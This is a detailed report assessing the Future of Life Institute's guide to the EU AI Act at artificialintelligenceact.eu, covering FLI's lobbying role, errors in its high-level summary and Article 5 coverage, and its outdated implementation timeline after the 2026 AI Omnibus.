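# The EU AI Act summaries, timelines and guides on artificialintelligenceact.eu

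## The website, its publisher and the law it explains

The website artificialintelligenceact.eu is a free guide to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has a searchable copy of the law, a ten-minute summary, a timeline of when the rules start to apply, a questionnaire for companies and more than two dozen explanatory articles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has run the site since 2021. FLI also lobbied the EU's institutions over what the Act should contain, so the site's explanations come from a party to the debate.

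### The AI Act in outline

The Act's formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its contents in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council's web page *Artificial intelligence act*, but most of its duties began to apply only later.

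The Act sets stricter rules for some AI systems than for others, depending mainly on what they are for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Companies may sell these only if they assess the risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, and make sure a human can oversee the system. The third level covers systems that must meet transparency rules. For example, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and video games.

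FLI's own homepage, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, has three categories where the official pages have four. It folds the chatbot rules into a remainder that is "largely left unregulated", which could mislead a chatbot company that stopped reading there. (Elsewhere on the site, FLI uses the four levels.)

Duties also depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The provider has more duties, while the deployer mostly has to supervise the system in use and report serious incidents.

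A scheme based on uses fits badly with a large language model, which has thousands of uses. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Their providers have transparency and copyright duties. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose "systemic" risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules and can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

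The Act applies in stages, from February 2025 to August 2028. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added the ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. An explanation written in 2024 may therefore now be wrong, even if it was correct when FLI published it.

### Who writes the pages, and who reads them

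FLI was founded in 2014 but came to Brussels only in 2021, when it hired Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher. It published its first *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August that year. The website's earliest post, Uuk (2021) in *The AI Act*, followed on 27 August. In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk took questions on an online forum (*AMA*) and listed the position paper and the "dedicated website" as examples of their EU work.

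Both remain the named contacts on the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page. Taylor Jones appears to do much of the day-to-day work. Jones's name is on the high-level summary and the overview of the AI Office, and Jones receives corrections from readers. Santeri Koivula, an EU Fellow at FLI, put together the page on whistleblowing with Karl Koch, and five compliance professionals wrote a guest post on the legal consequences of a company modifying an AI model.

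Some of the site's text is AI-generated. In the credits of *The AI Act Explorer*, the site's searchable copy of the law, FLI thanks a project called Digital Policy Alert for "our AI-generated Article summaries". FLI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the acknowledgement is at the bottom of a very long page, and a reader could easily use the summaries without seeing it.

The Future of Life Institute sorted the site's pages under three main menu headings in 2026. The table below subdivides headings that cover several subjects.

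| Part of the menu | Pages |
|---|---|
| The Act | AI Act Explorer; the Act's texts; high-level summary; institutional context; historic documents; historic timeline; analyses; assessment |
| Implementation, general | Implementation documents; implementation timeline; standard setting; whistleblowing |
| Implementation, member states | Tasks for member states; national implementation plans; regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) |
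| Implementation, AI Office | Overview; tasks; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models; Advisory Forum; Scientific Panel; why work there |
| Implementation, general-purpose AI | Who counts as a provider; the Commission's guidelines; introduction to the Code of Practice (a voluntary route to compliance); summary of the Code |
| Compliance | Compliance Checker (the questionnaire); guides on small businesses, AI therapy, staffing firms, transparency rules, AI literacy training and modified models |

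FLI says the site has more than 150,000 users a month and its fortnightly newsletter has over 40,000 subscribers, but gives no date or method for either figure. Web statistics often count browsers or devices as "users", so the number of people may be lower. The subscriber count could be out of date, because the box that advertises it still refers to "the proposed EU AI Act", even though the copyright notice below it is for 2026. FLI also calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" but offers no evidence for this.

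### Explaining a law while lobbying on it

FLI's main demand was that the Act cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission's first draft left out. According to Will Jones (2022) in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, FLI had argued for this ever since the draft appeared. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed including general-purpose AI, and Jones reported the news under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Shortly before, FLI had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants at which Uuk explained why and how to regulate such systems. The timing is at most weak evidence that the workshop influenced the proposal, because the assistants worked for the Parliament and the proposal came from a government.

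The campaign continued until the final negotiations. In October 2022 FLI published an open letter in which ten civil society groups, including EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on the providers of general-purpose systems, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records. The most detailed demands came the following summer, when Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked for independent assessors to examine general-purpose systems because "trusting private corporations to self-police" would not protect the public. They also wanted providers to check how their business customers used the systems, and a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement. When Germany, France and Italy proposed in November 2023 to exempt foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other companies build), FLI responded in the article *Protect the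 EU AI Act* that the exemption could make the law "a paper tiger".

FLI got part of what it asked for. The Act has binding rules for general-purpose models and an AI Office, although the Office is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. Providers must assess systemic risks themselves, and the Office can run its own evaluations. It is hard to establish how much of this is due to FLI. The news site news.am, summarising an article in Politico, reported that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most disputed elements and that most observers thought it was effective in Brussels.

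FLI's spending on EU advocacy is modest next to its income. For 2024 it declared €446,619, including salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* takes this figure from FLI's entry in the EU's lobbying register. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register, puts donations to FLI in 2024 at about €20.3 million, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation.

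That German entry lists the AI Act site among FLI's four websites, which means little by itself because the form asks for an organisation's web addresses. FLI's project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, is a better guide to how FLI sees the site, and it shows that the people who explained the law were also trying to change it. FLI writes there that "our policy team have set up a thematic website" and, further down, offers its position papers for download.

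This doesn't make any given explanation wrong. If the lobbying influenced the site, it most likely affected the choice of subjects. Ten of the 32 pages in the menu deal with general-purpose models or the AI Office, the two things FLI lobbied for. That is partly because readers needed help with the rules on general-purpose models sooner. Those rules have applied since August 2025, while those for high-risk systems are still to come.

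The recruitment notices are harder to explain that way. In August 2026 FLI ran a banner across the site advertising 40 new jobs at the AI Office, and it keeps a page on why people should work there. In the German register, FLI says its contacts with politicians focus on strengthening the state's capacity to deal with advanced AI and promoting agreements on military AI. Helping the AI Office hire directly serves the first aim. This is mild and quite open advocacy, but it goes beyond the "helpful, objective information" that FLI promises on the homepage.

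### Disclaimers and corrections

The site's footer names FLI as the body that maintains it and gives FLI's number in the EU's lobbying register. FLI states on the Explorer page that the resource "is not associated with the European Union", and on the page of the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* that it is "in no way affiliated" with the EU. FLI also says there that it built the tool because it believes the Act supports its mission of keeping AI beneficial and avoiding extreme risks. The footer has no such disclaimer, so someone who reaches an ordinary article from a search engine will see FLI's name without learning that the site is unofficial. The tools are free, and FLI lets other websites embed the Checker.

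The best evidence of FLI's good faith is the pair of changelogs in which it lists corrections to the two tools. On 15 February 2024 it fixed an error in one of the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, and credited Aleksandr Tiulkanov with a link to his explanation of the mistake. Eleven days later it added a batch of articles missing from the Explorer, including Article 3, which defines the Act's terms. FLI is just as frank in some of the entries for the Checker. A bug kept deployers from seeing any of their obligations until 26 March 2024, and FLI added the duty of AI literacy (training staff to understand the systems they use) only in April 2025, two months after it began to apply.

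FLI's changelog discloses more than most publishers of free legal guides do, but it covers only errors that somebody has noticed and fixed. No entry mentions the questions and answers below the Checker, which still give the maximum fine for prohibited practices as €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FLI attributes that figure to the Parliament's negotiating position, which the final Act replaced with €35 million or 7%.

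The last entry in the Explorer's log is dated 24 July 2024, when FLI loaded the version of the Act published in the EU's Official Journal. The Explorer still contained that version on 27 August 2026, a month after the AI Omnibus took effect. FLI labelled it correctly, which helps readers who already know that the law has changed. By then FLI was also inviting visitors to try a rebuilt Explorer, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes as covering the Code of Practice as well as the Act. Official merged texts are slow to appear, so readers may turn to private ones. After the Omnibus, a blogger named Michael compiled his own in *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, complaining that the EU "takes ages, if ever" to produce them.

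### Confusion with an official source

A hurried visitor could easily mistake artificialintelligenceact.eu for an official EU site, because its address ends in .eu and its header reads "EU Artificial Intelligence Act". EU institutions publish under europa.eu, but companies and residents across the EU can register names ending in .eu.

Documented cases of this are few and rather weak. The *EU AI Act* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, links to FLI's site as "EU AI Act Full Text" without mentioning FLI there, but it uses the label "Official Website" only for a European Parliament page. A compliance tracker goes further by listing FLI's articles, including the guest post on modified models, under the heading *AI regulations we monitor*. It marks them "effective" with a date, although articles don't come into force, but it also labels each one "explainer".

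Other writers attribute the site correctly. The blog post *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024) recommends the Explorer and credits it to FLI in the title. *EU AI Act*, a set of online notes on digital ethics, lists the Parliament's page as the official one and FLI's separately as "very detailed", then warns that much of FLI's funding came from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. No court, public authority or academic paper is known to have presented the site as an EU source.

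Published criticism of the site is even scarcer. The critics in Politico's article objected to FLI's priorities because they feared that talk of unlikely catastrophes would distract from more pressing problems, and the warning about Buterin concerns FLI's money. Neither the criticism nor the warning is about how the site explains the law. The Commission now provides official information about the law through its AI Act Service Desk and an information platform.

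## The high-level summary and its list of prohibited practices

The Future of Life Institute's *High-level summary of the AI Act* (2024) is the site's starting point for newcomers. The institute advertises it as "everything you need to know about the AI Act in ten minutes". It published the summary on 27 February 2024, before the Act's wording was final, and revised it on 30 May to match the Parliament's corrected text. A 2025 copy of the web page, made after the first prohibitions had begun to apply, still gives May 2024 as the date of the last update.

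The summary opens with four points on the levels of risk, the duties of providers, the duties of professional users, and general-purpose models. It then covers the prohibitions, high-risk systems and general-purpose models in more detail, and ends with notes on governance and dates.

FLI lists eight prohibited practices, as many as Article 5 of the Act then had:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, to their serious harm
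- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, to their serious harm
- social scoring, meaning rating people by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education
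- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with three exceptions

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that comes under the EU laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. It can also count as high-risk if it serves one of the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Annex III systems are exempt if they only do minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document why. The Omnibus has since narrowed the Annex I test. For example, a product that needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference no longer qualifies.

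FLI lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of open models have only the last two. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider has all four duties, even if the model is open, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

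FLI presents the page as covering everything, but it has large gaps. It doesn't mention fines. It says deployers have "some obligations" but doesn't list them, so a supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool learns almost nothing about what it has to do. The part on governance covers only the AI Office and general-purpose models, although national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. FLI's choice of subjects elsewhere on the site follows the same pattern.

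### Accuracy

Most of the summary is accurate when checked against the Act as it stood in 2025. FLI correctly says that the rules apply to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It also describes the exemption for open models correctly, and its lines on scraping faces and predicting crime closely follow the law.

Several other lines are simplified in ways that could mislead. FLI describes the bans on manipulation and exploitation as covering practices "causing significant harm", but Article 5 also covers practices "reasonably likely" to cause it. A company relying on FLI's wording might think a practice was allowed until it caused harm. FLI also omits a threshold that favours companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines require that manipulation "appreciably impair" a person's ability to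 make an informed decision.

FLI's description of social scoring is much too broad. It covers any scoring of behaviour or personal traits that leads to unfavourable treatment. The Act prohibits such scoring only if the treatment is also unjustified or disproportionate, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. If an insurer charges a driver somewhat more because a device in the car recorded frequent speeding, the practice would be prohibited under FLI's description but normally not under the Act.

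FLI writes that general-purpose models present systemic risks when their training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). Article 51 makes this threshold a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut, as FLI explains two sentences later. The first version was slightly better here because it said such models were "considered systemic".

FLI's use of "users" to mean deployers is a smaller problem. Early drafts of the Act also used the word this way, and FLI adds the correct term in brackets, but someone who searches the Act for the duties of users will have trouble finding them.

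The worst outright mistake is FLI's claim that AI systems are "always considered high-risk" if they profile individuals, which it says includes analysing their preferences and interests. By that test, a music app that recommends songs would be high-risk. Article 6 applies the rule only to systems with a use listed in Annex III, where it removes the exceptions for minor work. A tool that profiles job applicants is therefore high-risk even if it does only preparatory tasks, but the music app is not covered because recommending songs is not an Annex III use.

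Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of any AI system to act on their staff's AI literacy. This applies even to an office that runs an AI spam filter, so the common shorthand "minimal risk is unregulated" is wrong. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves this duty out of the summary. The Omnibus weakened the duty but did not abolish it. Under the amending law's text in FLI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

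FLI writes that police may use live facial recognition only when not using it "would cause considerable harm". Under Article 5(2), that harm is one factor police must consider, along with the consequences for people's rights. The practical difference is probably modest, because a court or independent authority must also find the use necessary and proportionate. Two other departures from the Act matter more. FLI doesn't mention that police can use the exceptions only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. It also ends its examples of serious crimes with "etc.", although the Act covers only crimes listed in Annex II that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

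Three other errors are minor:

- FLI writes that providers who don't follow a code of practice need another means of compliance "for Commission approval". Article 53(4) calls for assessment by the Commission, which sounds less like a licence.
- High-risk systems must supposedly log events that help to identify "national level risks". The Act has no such category. The phrase probably comes from the title of Article 79, which is about a national procedure for dealing with risky systems.
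- In the 2025 copy, the AI Office "will be established", although the same page links to two notices about jobs there.

### Emotion recognition at work

FLI's summary describes one prohibited practice as "inferring emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons". This line contains no error, but it loses much of the detail in Article 5(1)(f), which is only a little longer. The article prohibits selling an AI system or putting it into service for this purpose, as well as using it to infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The exception covers systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

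Neither text specifies whose emotions the ban covers. The Commission addressed this in its guidelines of 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban protects workers but not customers, so a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The Commission also considers pain and fatigue to be physical states, so a system that warns a pilot or professional driver of tiredness does not count as emotion recognition.

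The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't cover software that detects angry callers, although a call-centre manager who had read only the summary would probably think it did, because a call centre is a workplace. The software may well be high-risk, since emotion recognition is also in Annex III, where FLI's summary lists it under "non-banned biometrics". Using the same software on staff would be prohibited. Since a recorded call has both voices on it, the company would need to make sure that the software analyses only the customer's.

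On the Commission's reading, a haulage firm doesn't need the safety exception to use a fatigue alarm. The firm would mistakenly assume that the alarm was legal only because of the exception, and might worry about losing it if it also used the data to plan shifts.

FLI adds to the confusion by introducing its list as "types of AI system" that the Act prohibits. Article 5 prohibits practices, so the call-centre software is legal or illegal depending on whom it analyses. FLI's line also omits that selling such a system for use on staff itself breaches the Act.

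*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding and notes that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. FLI could not have used the guidelines in 2024, but the 2025 copy of the summary does not link to them either.

### The two prohibitions added in 2026

The AI Omnibus added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices by treating these two as one, but they are separate points in Article 5 and have different exceptions.

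Both bans cover more than apps made for the purpose. A company may not sell a system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A general image generator that undresses people in holiday photos on request could therefore be illegal, even if its maker never intended or advertised this. A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system in order to make such material. The ban doesn't cover edits to images of adults that expose no more of the body and don't change the nature of the sexual activity.

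The 2025 copy of the summary predates both prohibitions. FLI may have added them since, but anyone who uses the older text will miss rules that matter to every maker of image and video generators. In August 2026, FLI's original Explorer also lacked the new rules, but the rebuilt one included them.

### An AI-generated summary and no guide

The Future of Life Institute has apparently not published a separate guide to the practices prohibited by Article 5. In August 2026 it listed articles on AI therapy, staffing firms, whistleblowing and the transparency rules, but none on Article 5. This is odd, since the prohibitions were among the first rules to apply and carry the Act's highest fines.

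The site has the text of Article 5 with a short AI-generated summary above it. The Future of Life Institute labels this summary "Generated by CLaiRK, edited by us". CLaiRK is presumably the tool of Digital Policy Alert, the project that the institute thanks for such summaries, but a newcomer wouldn't know from the label that CLaiRK is an AI.

The summary needed more careful editing. As of September 2025, it omitted the ban on live facial recognition by police but included the exceptions to that ban, for finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. These exceptions came straight after the bans on scraping faces, inferring emotions and sorting people by biometric data. A reader would naturally conclude that police may scrape the internet for faces to find a missing child, which the Act doesn't allow. The summary also listed systems that "categorize people based on their biometric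 data" as banned, without limiting the ban to sensitive traits. Although the full legal text is just below, people read a summary so that they don't have to check it.

FLI also gives 2 February 2025 on this page as the article's "date of entry into force", but that is the date it began to apply. The whole Act had entered into force six months earlier.

### The homepage introduction

The homepage is less accurate than the summary. It reduces four risk levels to three and gives "government-run social scoring of the type used in China" as its example of a banned system. The example is correct, but the final Act also bans social scoring by companies. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, so the wording may date from then.

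The introduction also has a mistake about Brazil. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still wrote there that "Brazil's Congress passed a bill" on AI in late September 2021, but only the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had passed it. A May 2024 copy of the homepage had the same sentence, with a note that the bill still had to pass the Senate. FLI had removed that caveat by August 2025, which made a misleading sentence false. By then it had also changed "a proposed European regulation" to "a European regulation", so it may have cut the caveat while updating old text.

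### Copies and corrections

Other people began to copy the summary within weeks. *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024), a blog post of 14 March, reproduces the first version in full beside the European Parliament's press release. On 13 May, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, released an 18-minute recording of the summary that credits the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI revised the text on 30 May, but the recording's chapter list still has the old numbering, which puts Article 5 in "Title II" instead of Chapter II.

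Two universities have later versions. A site of the Polytechnic Institute of Bragança, in Portugal, has the revised web page. The University of Trieste, in Italy, has a course handout, *AI Act* (2024), which appears to be FLI's PDF edition of 30 May 2024. A student could think the handout is more official than it is, because it doesn't carry FLI's name and its subtitle is "Consolidated text", the EU's term for a law with its amendments merged in.

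The PDF and the web page should say the same thing, but FLI corrected them separately:

| Subject | First web version, February 2024 | Web page, 2025 copy | PDF edition, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of Article 5 | Title II | Chapter II | Chapter II |
| Term for professional users | Users | Users | Deployers, with one "users" left over |
| Unit for training compute | Operations per second | Operations | Operations per second |
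| Test for live facial recognition | "Considerable harm" if police don't use it | "Considerable harm" if police don't use it | "Harm", with attention to its seriousness, probability and scale |
| Systems with a use in Annex III | "Fails under" Annex III | "Falls under" Annex III | "Fails under" Annex III |

Neither edition has all the corrections. The PDF is better on deployers and comes closer to the Act on facial recognition. It also covers two points missing from the web page: the Commission's power to change the high-risk exceptions and its duty to publish guidance. But the PDF wrongly gives computing power in operations per second, which measure a computer's speed, while the Act counts all the operations used in training. A later PDF with FLI's name on it, which someone had saved by October 2025, repeats the mistake. FLI's changelogs cover the Explorer and the Checker but not the summary,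 so a teacher with an old handout has no list of what to fix.

Scholars and policy researchers seem to use the site mainly to find documents. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) deals with Article 5 but cites the site only as a place to download the 2021 proposal. A 2024 policy paper from the Robert Schuman Foundation links to the homepage.

The Omnibus has made all these copies even more outdated. None of them includes the two new prohibitions, and most still give the original deadlines for high-risk systems. The Bragança copy doesn't give those deadlines, but only because it omits the part on dates.

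## The implementation timeline

The deadlines in those copies are a small part of the Act's schedule. FLI published the whole schedule twice, first in an article of 28 February 2024 and then in a timeline marked as last updated on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force. Both were written for the original Act.

### The 2024 article

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Implementation* (2024) gives the deadlines in months from entry into force, because in February 2024 nobody knew when that would be. Rules for general-purpose models apply after 12 months, those for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III after 24, and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) after 36. Article 113 of the adopted Act has the same periods but sets the application dates on the second day of the month. The Act entered into force on the first, so adding the months to that date gives a result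 one day early.

FLI later added a notice above this list that it "was correct at the time of writing, but is now out of date", with a link to the newer timeline. For example, FLI listed a 24-month deadline for member states to pass rules on penalties, but the adopted Act's chapter on penalties began to apply after 12 months, on 2 August 2025. The mistake probably did little harm, because most of the fines had little practical effect for the first year. As the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) points out, the Act's enforcement rules applied only from August 2026.

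A worse mistake comes further down, in a part of the article that has no such notice. FLI puts "Definition of AI system" first in its list of subjects on which the Commission can adopt delegated acts, which amend or add to the details of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can't adopt delegated acts on that definition. Article 97 names every provision that the Commission can change or supplement in this way, and Article 3, which contains the definition, is missing from both the original version, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation*, and the amended version in the European Commission's *Article 97*.

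FLI cites Article 96 for this power, but that article only requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the definition. FLI lists those guidelines correctly at the end of the same piece. A company that believed the claim would think the Commission could bring its ordinary software under the Act by rewriting the definition. The error may come from the 2021 proposal, which would have let the Commission change a list of techniques that counted as AI.

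At least seven other citations are wrong:

| Subject | Article FLI cites | Correct article |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for Annex III systems | 111 | 113 |
| National rules on penalties | 57 | 99 |
| Deadline for codes of practice | 113 | 56 |
| Drafting of codes of practice | 97 | 56 |
| Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 6 | 72 |
| Detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes | 57 | 58 |
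| Commission's report on its delegated powers | 112 | 97 |

These numbers also show that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) edited the article after publishing it. In late February 2024 the draft law still had article numbers such as 68a and 68f, and FLI switched the Explorer to the final numbering only in April, according to its changelog. Some of the wrong citations probably date from that conversion. The article still shows only its original date.

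### The dated timeline

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementation Timeline* has 29 entries in date order, from the Act's publication on 12 July 2024 to a Commission report due on 2 August 2031. Nearly all begin with a label, usually for whoever has to act. Twelve are for the Commission, five are for member states, and four are for companies, under "Providers", "Operators" or "Providers & Deployers". Two are for the EU's large IT systems, such as border databases. Five more, labelled "Application", mark the Act's entry into force and the dates when parts of it begin to apply.

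The main dates are those of the original Act. The prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply from 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026 for those under Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I.

The labels are more useful to officials than to companies. A civil servant in a national ministry can pick out five entries as a to-do list. Most of a company's duties are under "Application", in legal shorthand. FLI's entry for 2 August 2026 reads "The remainder of the AI Act starts to apply, except Article 6(1)", and a maker of software for sorting job applications would need to know the Act quite well to see that this applies to them. The 2024 article was much clearer here because it named employment, education,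 biometrics and the other Annex III areas.

Nearly all the dates agree with the Act as published in 2024. The entries on systems already in use match Article 111, and those on reports due between 2028 and 2031 match Article 112. FLI also corrected the penalty deadline to 2 August 2025 and explained that it inferred this from the date the penalty articles apply.

The timeline gets the yearly review in Article 112 partly wrong. FLI describes it as a review "and possible amendments" of the prohibitions, but the Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses in Annex III every year, as the law firm Arendt notes in its timeline, *AI Act*. The Commission also can't amend the prohibitions itself, because Article 97, which lists its delegated powers, doesn't include Article 5. Adding the two new prohibitions in 2026 took an amending law.

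FLI also treats the plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale as part of the guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The original Act made these separate tasks and required a binding template for the monitoring plan.

FLI's dated timeline omits one deadline that its 2024 article included, for the Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents, due after 12 months. FLI introduces the timeline as listing "all of the key dates you need to be aware of". It does link to fuller lists of official tasks, including a list of the Commission's duties by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament.

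### A miscounted month

One date in the timeline is a month late because of a counting error. Article 97 gives the Commission its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024 and requires a report on them at least nine months before the period ends. The Act doesn't give a date for the report, so FLI had to calculate one. Its entry reads "1 December 2028 (which is 9 months prior to 1 August 2029)", but nine months before 1 August 2029 is 1 November 2028.

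The correct deadline is 1 November 2028, nine months before 1 August 2029. FLI gives the Commission until 1 December, which is a month too long. The AI Omnibus did not change this deadline, but it added two delegated powers that run for five years from 27 July 2026, so the Commission must report on those by 27 October 2030.

This error won't harm any company, because the deadline binds only the Commission. It can help identify copying, though. The date isn't in the Act, so anyone else who gives 1 December 2028 has either made the same mistake or copied it, directly or through someone else.

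*The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote in 2026 before the Omnibus took effect, gives the same miscounted date, "December 1, 2028", for a report on the delegated powers. Other entries also resemble FLI's. Both timelines note at the date of entry into force that none of the Act's requirements apply yet, and both follow the report with the expiry of the powers on 1 August 2029 "unless this period is extended". Kennedys doesn't credit FLI, but the shared miscount and phrases make reuse likely. It may have been indirect, through another website or a chatbot, because the report's date is the only one Kennedys writes with the month first, and FLI doesn't write it that way.

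The date doesn't seem to have spread widely. *The EU AI Act Timeline* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, lists neither 1 November nor 1 December 2028. The Commission's timeline omits the report.

### Missed deadlines

FLI lists what the law requires by a given date. It doesn't add whether anyone did it, and for several entries nobody had. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a commentary published after the Omnibus, follows up on the main ones:

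| Date on FLI's timeline | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published on 10 July 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | Member states name their authorities | Several had still not done so in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | First yearly review of the prohibitions | Published on 22 May 2026 |
| 2 February 2026 | Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft published on 19 May 2026, open for comment until 23 July |

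The guidance on serious incidents, which FLI had dropped from its list, was also late. The Commission began consulting on a draft in September 2025, a month after the final version was due, and had not finished the guidance by July 2026.

FLI's wording, "Codes of practice shall be ready by this date", is a fair paraphrase of the legal duty, and it remained one after the Commission missed the deadline. But a reader who came to the page in June 2025 would have assumed that the Code existed. Kennedys handled this better, however much it took from FLI. It lists the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 and says that the Commission "was expected to" publish the high-risk guidelines by February 2026.

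These delays led lawmakers to change the law. In a recital of the AI Omnibus, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they say compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and negotiators agreed on new dates in May 2026. A company that relied on FLI's timeline during those months had no warning that the 2 August 2026 deadline was in doubt.

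### After the AI Omnibus

The amended dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started. On 23 August, FLI's timeline still listed the original dates and was marked "Last updated: 1 August 2024".

| Rule | Original date | Date since the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
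| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
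| Commission guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

Several countries may set up a sandbox together. The marking rule, Article 50(2), requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable as such.

The page also has a "You are here" marker that moves down the list as time passes. Apart from the site's banner, its position is the only visible difference between the Future of Life Institute's timeline on 13 May and on 23 August. By August the marker had moved past the entry for 2 August 2026, which made the outdated timeline look current. A visitor would have gathered that the rules for hiring tools and credit scoring already applied, when they were more than 15 months away.

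Most of the outdated dates are too early, so a company that follows them will spend money sooner than it has to but won't break the law. However, the page leaves out two new prohibitions, which a company relying on it could violate.

The postponement also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in March 2027 and never significantly changes its design. The tool would have had to comply from the first sale under the original dates, but under the amended ones it counts as an existing system, and the high-risk rules may never apply to it. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must still comply by 2 August 2030. FLI's entry still had 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption.

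The correct dates were elsewhere on the site, but only as legal text. By 29 August the Future of Life Institute had put the amended Articles 111 and 113 online with the rest of the Omnibus. A one-line notice like the one on the 2024 article would have been enough to warn readers. But the 2024 article's notice now made things worse by sending readers to the outdated timeline for "up-to-date" information.

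At the bottom of the timeline, FLI promises to add "any new key dates announced by official European Union bodies". It revised another explainer on 31 August 2026 and may have corrected the timeline since, but no corrected version is known.

### Other timelines

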